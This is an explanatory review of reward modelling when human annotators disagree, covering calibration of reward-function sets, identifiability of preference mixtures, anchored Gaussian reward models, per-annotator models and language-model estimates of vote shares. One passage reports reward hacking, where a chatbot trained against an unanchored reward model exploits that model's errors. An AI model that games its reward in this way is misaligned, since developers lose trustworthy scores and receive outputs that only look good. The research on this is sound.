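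A small set of reward functions is provably enough to approximate how annotators split between two responses. Suppose we could pick k annotators at random and write down each one's reward function. For any pair, the share of the k functions that score A higher is then like the result of polling a panel of k annotators. If p is the share of all annotators who prefer A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Because random sets achieve this on average, at least one set must do as well or better. A mean squared error of 0.01, equivalent to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, therefore requires at most 25 functions, however many people or prompts there are.

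The proof shows such a set exists, but nobody observes annotators' complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares. The functions needn't correspond to real groups of people, since many sets can produce the same vote shares.

A calibrated set can include a function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak unless the original set is very accurate. If the original error is 0.01 and a developer removes up to 20% of the total weight, the proof guarantees only that the error stays below 0.09, a typical gap of 30 points.

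In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time:

1. They train the first reward model on soft labels.
2. They subtract the set's predicted share from the annotators' share for each pair, which gives the remaining error.
3. They train another reward model to predict that error.
4. They add the new model to the set, recalculate all the weights and return to step 2.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and the first model does too. The set then predicts 100% for A, which is 40 points too high, and this error pushes the next model towards B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two models together match the annotators' vote.

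The researchers built sets of up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, for four datasets. They compared each set's error on new prompts with the lowest error possible when each response has a single score and the higher-scoring response always gets the vote. This lower limit is 0.0625 for a pair that annotators split 3–1 and 0.25 for a 2–2 split. Two to four models were enough to get below the limit on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six.

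On two of the datasets, a set of reward functions could beat the limit for a single score without learning anything about which pairs divide people. A reward function and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predict a 50–50 split on every pair. If p is the majority's share, their error is (p − 0.5)², while the limit for a single score is (1 − p)². The limit minus their error is 0.75 − p, so they beat the limit whenever the majority's share averages less than 75%. Halpern and colleagues report averages of 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2, but 76% for PersonalLLM and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries.

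The other two datasets provide better evidence, but PersonalLLM uses ten AI reward models as annotators, and the Reddit set has only 3,217 pairs. The comparison also omits a strong baseline, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. Such a model can predict 60% for a pair because its margin gives a probability.

Small panels inflate the measured error. Halpern and colleagues show that it equals the true error plus the average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share of people who prefer one response and n is the number of annotators. With four annotators, a perfectly calibrated set of reward models would still show an error of 0.0625 on evenly divided questions. The added error is the same for every set, so researchers can still compare sets.

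The trained functions each ranked 100 responses to the same prompts, and their rankings differed. But when the user asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top choices of five functions were all cautious and neutral, differing mainly in tone and emphasis. All the responses came from one language model, so there may have been no strongly opposed answers to choose between. On this evidence, the method captures differences in style more clearly than opposing positions on a contested question.

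### Can AI models supply the vote shares?

A language model can give a probability for each answer at a tiny fraction of the cost of a panel. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to do this for two datasets. In one, five people labelled each news sentence as factual, opinion or mixed. In the other, several people labelled each social media comment for hate speech. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's output and the human vote shares. "Top answer only" means the model's most likely category counts as 100%.

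| Model | News, probabilities | News, top answer only | Hate speech, probabilities | Hate speech, top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The probabilities were closer to the human votes in every case, though the gain for GPT-5.6 Luna on hate speech was small. For "factual" and "opinion", a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that label, but there was no such pattern for "mixed", the label that most resembles a contested case.

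*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) is more negative about emotions, as its title indicates. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) is more favourable. It compared hate-speech classifiers trained on language-model labels and on human labels, using a test that gives more weight to items on which people agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers trained on GPT labels scored 0.024 to 0.057 higher with three of the four underlying models and 0.014 lower with the fourth. But a classifier can do well on this test by getting the clear cases right, so the result doesn't show that language models can predict vote shares.

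An AI estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a small panel on a single pair. If it is typically off by 15 percentage points, it is about as good as the votes of 11 people on an evenly divided question. But by Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, and only the noise tends to cancel out over thousands of similar training pairs. Asking the same AI model ten times only gives a more precise estimate of that model's average answer. Using several AI models, as PersonalLLM does, shows how those models differ, which may have little to do with how people differ.

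Human votes on a random sample can correct some of this bias. If an AI model predicts that 70% of people on average would prefer the longer response, but the sample shows 60%, the developer can subtract 10 points from the overall estimate. Wang and Li used corrections of this type to estimate how labels varied between groups of texts, such as news from left-wing and centrist outlets. The AI's probabilities gave more accurate estimates than its top answers in five of nine comparisons without human labels, and in all nine with the correction. Wang and Li conclude that AI probabilities complement human judgments rather than replace them. They did not train a reward model, and their correction applies to averages over many texts, whereas a reward model would need an accurate vote share for each pair or errors that cancel out.

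## Can pairwise choices show how divided people are?

Pairwise choices alone can't show how divided people are. Two populations can split the same way on every pair of responses while disagreeing about different things, and a population with no opinions can produce the same votes. A developer learns more by asking each person to rank three or more responses, or by recording which choices came from the same person. A method from 2026 adds labels for whether each response passes two fixed standards. These labels give the predicted spread of scores a definite scale, but so far they have come from AI models, so the spread may not reflect how much people disagree.

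### What unlimited votes would leave open

Larger panels correct the errors that small panels make in estimating vote shares, but some questions would stay open even if the whole population voted on every pair. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If a restaurant records only the total bill for each couple, the owner can learn the average bill very precisely after a million dinners, but how couples divide it is not identifiable from those records.

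Bradley-Terry scores have a mild form of this problem, since the votes determine them only up to a constant. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a single overall ranking requires comparisons that connect all the items. Reward-model data don't meet this condition because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. They never compare advice about rent with an answer about spelling, for example. The scores for each prompt therefore have their own arbitrary constant. This does little harm as long as developers use only the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

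### Three populations with the same votes

Suppose a user asks how to prepare for a job interview, and annotators compare three responses. Response A is short and neutral in tone, B is medium-length and formal, and C is long and chatty.

In the length population, people care only about length. Half want a short answer and rank the responses A, B, C, and the other half want a long one and rank them C, B, A. In the tone population, people care only about tone. Half rank the responses B, A, C, and the other half rank them C, A, B. In the coin-flip population, people have no preference and pick at random.

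Every pair splits 50–50 in all three populations, and polling more people would only confirm this. So the soft label for each pair is 50%, and a Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses equal scores.

Yet the populations call for different decisions. If a chatbot can give everyone only one answer, B is the natural compromise in the length population, because nobody ranks it last. In the tone population the compromise is A. The coin-flip population has no conflict to settle, so any of the responses would do. (A ranking doesn't record whether people find their second choice acceptable, so even these compromises might please nobody.)

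Populations that are divided differently can produce the same pairwise vote shares. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so it takes five numbers to describe how a population divides among the rankings, since the sixth share follows from the rest. Pairwise votes give only three numbers, one for each pair. With five responses, there are 120 rankings but only ten vote shares, and a Bradley-Terry model reduces those ten shares to four margins.

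Pairwise calibration doesn't solve the problem, because it accepts any set of reward functions that matches the vote shares. A set with one function that ranks the responses A, B, C and another that ranks them C, B, A would be perfectly calibrated for the tone population, even though nobody in it holds either ranking.

### What a second choice from the same person adds

The populations can be told apart once the same person makes two of the choices. Suppose each annotator compares A with B and then B with C. The table shows how often each combination of answers would occur.

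| One person's two choices | Length population | Tone population | Coin-flip population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| A over B, C over B | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B over A, B over C | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B over A, C over B | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If different people made the two choices, each combination would occur 25% of the time in every population. Showing how divided people are requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and most preference datasets don't include that information.

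A full ranking contains the same link. If asked to rank all three responses, people in the length population would give only A, B, C or C, B, A, and people in the tone population would give only B, A, C or C, A, B. Even asking each person for just their favourite would separate the populations. People in the length population would pick A or C, people in the tone population would pick B or C, and the coin-flippers would pick all three equally often.

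Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with the general result that when annotators differ, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences behind them, and developers need rankings of three or more responses. Their statement refers to finite data, but the three populations show that even unlimited pairwise data wouldn't be enough.

Rankings of three responses don't fully describe a population's preferences when there are more than three responses to compare. With four responses there are 24 possible rankings, so a full description takes 23 numbers. Vote shares on every pair supply six of them, and rankings of every set of three supply 14, including those six. The other nine require rankings of all four. Collecting one ranking from each person also can't distinguish people who rank at random from a population divided evenly among all the possible rankings, in which each person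 would give the same ranking again.

Asking annotators to rank three responses instead of comparing two takes little extra work. Each annotator reads one more response, and the ranking contains three linked comparisons instead of one. A developer who then splits the ranking into separate pairs and drops the record of who made them loses the links between the comparisons.

Statisticians have for some time used linked preferences to find different types of voter in ranking data. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier methods. Some used full rankings, in which all the preferences come from one person. Others used groups of comparisons known to come from the same person or type of person.

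### A spread without a scale

The mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning, also called the Gaussian reward model, predicts a bell curve of scores for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that pairwise choices don't determine these curves, even though the curves appear to measure division directly. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

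In an earlier example, A had a mean of 1, B had a mean of 0 and both had a standard deviation of 2, so the model predicted a 64% share for A. Doubling everything gives means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 4. The difference in means and the spread of the difference both double, so the prediction is still 64%. A standard deviation of 4 is therefore no evidence of more disagreement than a standard deviation of 2.

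The proof considers one multiplier for the whole dataset, but the multiplier can also differ between prompts, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. A developer could double the means and standard deviations for the rent question and leave the spelling question alone without changing the predictions for either. This undermines the most obvious use of the spread, finding the prompts that divide people. In practice, one network scores every prompt, and its shared parameters push the scores towards a common scale, but nothing in the votes ensures that this scale is right.

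The r² that Siththaranjan and colleagues use to summarise a dataset partly avoids the problem. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, both variances in the formula quadruple and r² stays the same. But adding 5 to the means for half the prompts would raise the variance of the means, and therefore r², without changing any prediction.

The model learns least about the spread when opinion is evenly divided. If two responses have equal means, the predicted share is 50% whatever their standard deviations are. A Gaussian model trained on the length population would give the three responses equal means, and a standard deviation of 0.1 would fit the votes as well as one of 10. When the means differ, comparisons among several responses to one prompt give some information about their relative spreads. But many datasets have only two responses per prompt, which leaves a single vote share for estimating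 the difference in means and both spreads.

### When votes can reveal two types of annotator

We can learn more from pairwise choices if we assume more about the annotators. Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a population with two types of annotator, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of annotators belong to the first type, the overall share preferring A to B is 0.3 times that type's probability of choosing A plus 0.7 times the other type's.

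This model isn't always identifiable, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Annotators fall into two types of equal size, and both types score every response except D and E at 0. In one population, half the annotators score both D and E at 1.39 and the other half score both at −1.39. In a second population, half score D at 1.39 and E at −1.39, and the other half do the reverse. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair. Yet no annotator in the first population prefers D or E over the other, while in the second they are the most divisive pair, with each half choosing its favourite 94% of the time.

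Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases are rare. If there are at least five responses and we know the exact vote share on every pair, the votes determine both types' margins and the size of each type for almost every possible mixture. The only ambiguity left is which type to call the first. Mathematicians call this generic identifiability. Exceptions exist, but scores and group sizes drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing one. The example with D and E is an exception because the two types are equal in size and have exactly opposite scores.

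Four responses aren't enough because they give only six vote shares for seven unknowns, which are three margins for each type and the size of one type. Five responses give ten shares for nine unknowns, but having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the researchers rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations. Under suitable conditions, such a system has the same number of solutions for almost all values of its parameters, so they only had to check one well-chosen mixture by computer. For that mixture, the system had two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the types swapped. They then extended the result to any larger number of responses.

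The length and tone populations don't contradict this theorem. They have only three responses, and each member always makes the same choice between any two of them, which would require infinite Bradley-Terry scores. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about annotators and different data.

| Assumption about annotators | Data, in unlimited amounts | What the data determine |
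|---|---|---|
| All share one Bradley-Terry model | Comparisons that connect every response | Scores, up to a constant |
| Each response's value follows a bell curve | Every pair | At best, means and spreads up to a shift and a common multiplier |
| Two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry model | Every pair among five or more responses | Both types and their sizes, apart from rare exceptions |
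| Any mixture of rankings | Every pair | The vote shares and nothing more |
| Any mixture of rankings | Rankings of three responses | The share of people holding each ranking of those three |

The theorem for two types is of little practical help in training a reward model. Preference datasets rarely include votes on all ten pairs of five responses to a prompt, and nobody knows that annotators come in exactly two types. Mixtures close to an exception are also very hard to tell apart. Suppose one type in the example with D and E makes up 51% of annotators instead of 50%. The share preferring E to one of the neutral responses is then 50.6% in one population and 49.4% in the other. Using only that pair, it would take about 7,000 votes to tell the populations apart. In their September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues still describe Bradley-Terry mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

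### Fixing the scale with two anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes a fix for the Gaussian model. It supplements the comparisons with two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether the response's value reaches a low threshold and a high one. Together they amount to rating each response as bad, normal or good.

Two thresholds are enough because a bell curve has two unknowns. If a response has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of labels that pass a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/σ). Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that match the pass rates at the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂. Then

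σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them 90% and 40% of the time. On a standard bell curve, 90% of values lie below 1.28 and 40% lie below −0.25, so z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.25. The thresholds are 2 apart and the z values are 1.53 apart, so the standard deviation is 1.30 and the mean is 0.67. Doubling the mean and standard deviation would now change the predicted pass rates, so the anchors rule it out. The anchors also put different prompts on a common scale, if the labelers apply the same standard to each prompt.

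If the two thresholds are very close together, their labels are nearly the same, so the second adds little. If the thresholds are extreme, almost every response passes or almost every response fails.

Anchors don't remove the assumption that people's values follow a bell curve. Suppose a response divides people into two camps, with 40% of labels failing both thresholds, 10% passing only the low one and 50% passing both. The pass rates are 60% and 50%, so the fitted curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7.9. Its width correctly reflects the division, but the curve also implies that about one person in six values the response at 9 or more, and the labels contain no evidence of that.

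Training minimises the soft-label loss on the comparisons plus a tenth of the loss on the anchors. The researchers prove that the learned means and spreads approach the true ones as both datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller dataset. The proof assumes that the anchors and votes come from the same distribution of values.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. For the anchors, they scored every response with Skywork's open 3-billion-parameter reward model or with one of two DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. They set the low and high thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

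The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Meta's smallest Llama-3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 44.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 58.6% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 48.1% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
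| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 67.0% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 55.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 58.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

Skywork's anchors gave the best result on every dataset, though they tied for first on PersonalLLM. The gain was large on MultiPref and tiny on PersonalLLM. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, no anchored model beat the soft-label Bradley-Terry model by more than 1.3 points.

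Larger models benefited less consistently from anchors. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the soft-label Bradley-Terry model reached 72.6% accuracy on RewardBench, the Gaussian model without anchors reached 78.3%, and the Gaussian model with anchors reached 80.7% to 83.1%. After training on HelpSteer2, the accuracies were 87.1%, 88.2% and 87.6% to 88.8%, respectively, so the anchors made almost no difference.

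In the Gaussian model without anchors, the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the mean. Adding anchors weakened this correlation.

Anchors also made the reward model safer to train against. The researchers used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small chatbot, then scored its responses to 500 new prompts with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. With the unanchored Gaussian model or majority labels, the scores soon fell because of reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits errors in the reward model. With anchors, the scores stayed high. People didn't judge the responses.

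### Whose spread do the anchors recover?

The experiments don't show that the anchored spread measures disagreement between people. In the worked example, 90% of people think a response passes one threshold and 40% think it passes the other. In the experiments, one AI model gave each response a single score, so the response either passed a threshold or didn't. Pass rates between 0% and 100% arise only because the reward model treats similar responses alike.

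Suppose Skywork's model scores 100 similar responses, and 90 pass the low threshold and 40 the high one. A reward model that can't tell these responses apart will learn from the anchors that each has a standard deviation of 1.30. This spread reflects how hard the scorer's verdicts are to predict from the text, not disagreement between judges, since a single scorer produced every label. The human votes also affect the predicted spread through the soft-label loss, but for the reasons above they can't correct its scale.

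The researchers checked the spread against known true values only in a simulation with invented prompts and responses. There the anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads, and it still beat the unanchored model when the researchers replaced up to 40% of the anchors with wrong ones. But they chose the wrong anchors at random. An AI judge with a consistent bias, such as one toward formal prose, would make errors that don't cancel out.

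Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from copying a better model. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on that benchmark, so its labels carry information about which responses are good, in addition to anything they reveal about spread. Training an ordinary single-score reward model on the same labels would be a useful comparison, but the experiments don't include one. Copying can't explain all of the gain, since some models trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored higher than that judge's own 81.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, for example, reached 83.1%.

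The researchers also discarded every pair with a soft label of exactly 50%, which removed unanimous ties but also the most divided cases, the evenly split votes. PersonalLLM has no human voters. Neither benchmark tests whether a wide spread identifies the pairs that divide people, which the *Diverging Preferences* experiments did test.

The method allows human anchors, which would be a better test. HelpSteer2 already contains ratings from several people for each response, and these could supply pass rates at two thresholds. Chua and colleagues' Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, which is close to one anchor.

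But people also differ in how strictly they rate. Zhang and colleagues describe two users who rate the same three films out of ten. One gives 1, 4 and 7, and the other gives 7, 8 and 9. With thresholds at 3 and 6, the first film fails both for one user and passes both for the other. Its pass rate is 50% at both thresholds, so the two z values are equal and the formula gives an infinite spread. Yet the users rank the films in the same order, so they would make the same choice on every pair.

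## Does modelling each annotator recover the disagreement?

Modelling each annotator recovers some of the disagreement that a pooled score hides, but the best results come from tests on artificial users. In those tests, a reward model given 10 to 30 of a new user's choices predicts that user's other choices better than a pooled model does. For real annotators, gains over simple guessing range from large to almost nothing, and the main test covered only people whose labels were already in the training data.

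All of these models need a record of which choices came from the same person, because linking each person's choices can distinguish populations with identical vote shares.

### What knowing the annotator adds

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A chatbot that always gives the majority's choice disappoints the other 49%. If it gives each response in proportion to its support, it disappoints everyone about half the time. A chatbot that knows each person's preference could satisfy them all.

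In the same example, a pooled model, which doesn't know who is choosing, can predict at most 51% of the votes. If each person has a fixed preference, a perfect annotator-level model can predict 100%. But if everyone picks the first response at random 51% of the time, neither model can exceed 51%. The annotator-level model's gain in accuracy over the pooled model therefore indicates how much of a split depends on who is choosing.

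### One output per annotator

The simplest design gives each annotator a separate output. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested it on detecting hate speech and emotions in social media posts. One of their datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 posts and 18 annotators, about three of whom labelled each post.

The model first uses BERT, a small language model, to turn a post into 768 numbers. Each of its 18 small output layers, known as heads, then converts those numbers into the probability that one particular annotator would call the post hateful.

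If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, training adds up the losses for their three heads and updates those heads along with the shared language model. The other 15 heads don't change, though their predictions benefit when the shared model improves. On a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction, so the model estimates 18 votes where the dataset would have only three labels.

Davani and colleagues measured how much the heads' predictions varied on each post. In all seven of their tasks (hate speech and six emotions), that variation matched the annotators' disagreement better than traditional estimates of a model's uncertainty. One common estimate, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output changes.

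The multi-head model was also at least as accurate as a model trained on majority labels. But Davani and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the heads' majority vote with the annotators' majority label, which doesn't measure how well each head predicts its own annotator.

Each head needs many labels from its annotator. The average annotator of the Gab Hate Corpus labelled about 4,800 posts, far more than most people will ever judge. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting* that some annotators of GoEmotions, the other dataset Davani and colleagues used, labelled as few as three comments. They also mention a hate-speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators. A model of this kind has no head for someone whose labels weren't in the training data.

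### Juries, embeddings and clusters

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, also predicts each annotator's label, but the developer decides whose predictions count. As Belay and colleagues describe it, the developer selects jurors from different social groups, and the model predicts their joint verdict on a new example. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of religious annotators and 70% of non-religious ones would find a joke about a priest acceptable. A jury with equal numbers from each group would be evenly split, while one with three religious members for every non-religious member would be 60–40 against the joke. Pooling the labels also gives each group a weight, but nobody notices the choice because the weights depend on whom the developer happened to hire.

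Jury learning needs personal information that most preference datasets lack. Belay and colleagues list gender, race, education, political affiliation, age, parental status and religiosity.

A learned embedding needs only an anonymous ID for each annotator. The model stores a short list of numbers for each one and adjusts them during training, and a single shared network takes the text and the list as input. If two annotators usually give the same labels, their lists tend to become similar, so the network can use what it learned about one to predict the other. Belay and colleagues cite AART, a 2024 method by Mokhberian and colleagues, as an example. A new annotator has no list until the model has some of their labels.

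Belay and colleagues themselves group annotators into clusters, so that people with few labels can share one head. Their method has four steps:

1. They find the texts that two annotators both labelled and calculate their agreement. For tasks with one label per text they use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.
2. They repeat this for every pair of annotators and group those who agree most.
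3. Within each cluster, they take a majority vote on each text.
4. They train a model with one head per cluster.

The correction for chance matters when one label is rare. If two annotators each call 10% of posts hateful at random, they will still agree on 82% of posts. Two annotators who use the label at that rate and agree on 80% of posts would have a kappa slightly below zero, even though 80% sounds high.

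Belay and colleagues tested clustering on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report that it significantly improved classification compared with both majority voting and one head per annotator. But they too scored models against the majority label. They also set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators that any text had, regardless of how many camps there were. In their Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, 11 annotators form three clusters because each text had at least three labels. The majority vote within each cluster then hides any disagreement among its members, as it does in a full dataset.

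Clustering by agreement also fails when annotators rarely judge the same items. With 100 responses there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two people who each compare 50 random pairs share only half a pair on average. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid this by counting, for each person and each response, how many comparisons the response won minus how many it lost. Each person is then described by 100 numbers instead of a mostly empty list of 4,950 pairs, so people can be compared even if they judged different pairs.

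Wu and colleagues assume that people come in a fixed number of types and that each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that when there are about as many people as responses, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows roughly with the square of the number of types. The method requires everyone to choose from the same list of responses, so it suits a shop's catalogue better than a chatbot's conversations.

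### Inferring a person from a few choices

Chatbot users can't label thousands of texts, and they ask different questions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which uses two to eight of a person's choices to infer what kind of person they are.

VPL's encoder takes a person's earlier comparisons, each with its prompt, chosen response and rejected response, and summarises them as a bell curve over possible codes for that person, where a code is a short list of numbers. The reward model takes a code drawn from that curve and a new response, and outputs a score for that response, specific to that person. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the person's choices, plus a penalty for curves that differ too much from a standard bell curve. The penalty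 keeps everyone's codes in the same region, so a new person's code is likely to resemble those the reward model was trained on.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. They simulated users who each choose responses by one quality. In the version with two types of user, one type chooses the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. They removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a pooled model had almost nothing to learn.

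*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar test with newer and larger language models. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Poddar and colleagues, two types | Poddar and colleagues, four types | Kim and Kim, two types | Kim and Kim, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
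| Bradley-Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional preference learning | 49.6% | 52.9% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | – | – | 63.7% | 62.2% |

VPL did much better than the pooled models in the original test but no better in the later one. The tests must have differed, because the pooled models beat chance in only one of them.

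Kim and Kim trace VPL's failure on four types to posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every person nearly the same code. The reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, and early in training the code is unreliable because it is inferred from a few noisy comparisons. The penalty falls to zero if the encoder assigns everyone the standard normal distribution, so training can settle there, leaving an ordinary pooled reward model that doesn't use the code.

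One way to check for collapse is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite taste. When VPL worked, it gave the two users codes with opposite signs, but when it collapsed, it gave them the same code.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, adds a loss that pushes the codes of each user and their imaginary opposite towards being mirror images, and changes how the network builds and uses the codes. This raised accuracy by about five points with four types, but by only one point with two. With two types, VPL hadn't collapsed and its codes still distinguished users (about 91% of the numbers in them varied between users), but it predicted choices no better than a pooled model.

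### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler design. Their reward model computes a fixed set of features for each response, and each person has a weight for each feature:

score for person h = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

For the user who is panicking about a presentation, the features could be bluntness and sympathy. The blunt reply scores 2 on bluntness and 0 on sympathy, and the kind reply scores 0 and 2. For an annotator with weights of 1 and 0, the blunt reply is ahead by 2, and the model predicts an 88% chance that they will choose it. For an annotator with weights of 0 and 1, the predicted chance is 12%. If annotators were split evenly between the two kinds, a pooled model would give both replies the same score.

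The features don't have names in practice. The model learns them from the comparisons together with every annotator's weights, so this is a multi-head model with very small heads. For a new person, the researchers freeze the features and fit only the weights, usually 32 numbers. This is ordinary logistic regression, which works with few examples and can't get stuck in a bad solution during training. *FaST* (2025) describes a similar weighted sum in which a separate frozen model scores each feature, so only the personal weights are left to learn.

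Barreto and colleagues tested their design on artificial users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. They trained the model on comparisons by some of these users and tested it on 500 others. With 10 choices from each new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. With 30 it adapted well, and more choices brought only slight further gains.

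Three comparisons from this experiment help to explain the result:

- Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each new user was no better than leaving it alone. Its features came from pooled training, which apparently hadn't kept what was needed to tell users apart.
- Larger personal models did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for 10 examples.
- Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when the researchers put the 10 choices in the prompt.

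If the first of these findings holds for real people, a developer can't train on pooled data and add personalisation afterwards, but has to include annotator IDs from the start.

The test suits the design, though, because each artificial user's preference is an exact weighted sum of features, as the model assumes, and these users never make mistakes. In a more demanding test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time. With 50 choices from the held-out model, their design matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. These reward models were trained on pooled human data, so they probably differ less from one another than real people do.

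### How much data, and from whom

A developer with a budget for 1,000 comparisons could ask 10 people for 100 choices each or 1,000 people for one. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's average loss in training can stray from its average loss over the whole population. With m people who make n choices each, and m large, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the loss varies across one person's choices, and B is how much the average loss varies across people. If W and B are equal, the limit is seven times as high with 10 people as with 1,000. Extra choices from the same people reduce only the W term, so a model trained on a few people can remain wrong about everyone else however many choices they make.

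By the formula, it is best to collect one choice from each person. But the formula only bounds the gap between training and the population, and a single choice gives almost no information about that person's weights. A developer who wants personal predictions needs many people and enough choices from each.

Poddar and colleagues found that, in simulated robot tasks, VPL reached the same performance with half as many questions when it selected the ones whose answers would reveal most about the user. They didn't test this with chatbots.

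PRISM, the collection of conversations that Jha had to set aside, has some of the features needed to test whether modelling each annotator recovers the disagreement. Its conversations with about 1,500 people include controversial topics on which participants may disagree, and a model can link each choice to the person who made it.

No two PRISM participants labelled the same item, so Belay and colleagues' clustering wouldn't work on the dataset. VPL and reward features could still use it, since they relate people to one another through the text of their choices. But if one participant prefers cautious answers about abortion and another prefers direct ones about immigration, PRISM can't show whether they would disagree about the same answer.

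### Predicting real annotators

For the LeWiDi-2025 task on individual annotators, Leonardelli and colleagues compared the teams' predictions with always guessing the most common label.

For irony and inference, the error in the table is the share of labels a system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which use numerical scales, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale's range.

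| Dataset | Annotators | Most common label | Opt-ICL (overall winner) | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled almost everything, about 500 items each. These annotators also explained their labels, and the three best systems used the explanations. Hardly any preference dataset has that much information about each annotator.

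On irony, only the winner did significantly better than guessing the most common label, and it was still wrong 29% of the time. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made this dataset difficult. That can't be the whole explanation, because sarcasm had more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37 on average, against 186 for irony), yet the winner improved much more on sarcasm. Part of the reason may be that people use sarcasm's six-point scale in consistently strict or generous ways, which a few examples can reveal, while a yes-or-no judgment of irony depends more on the post.

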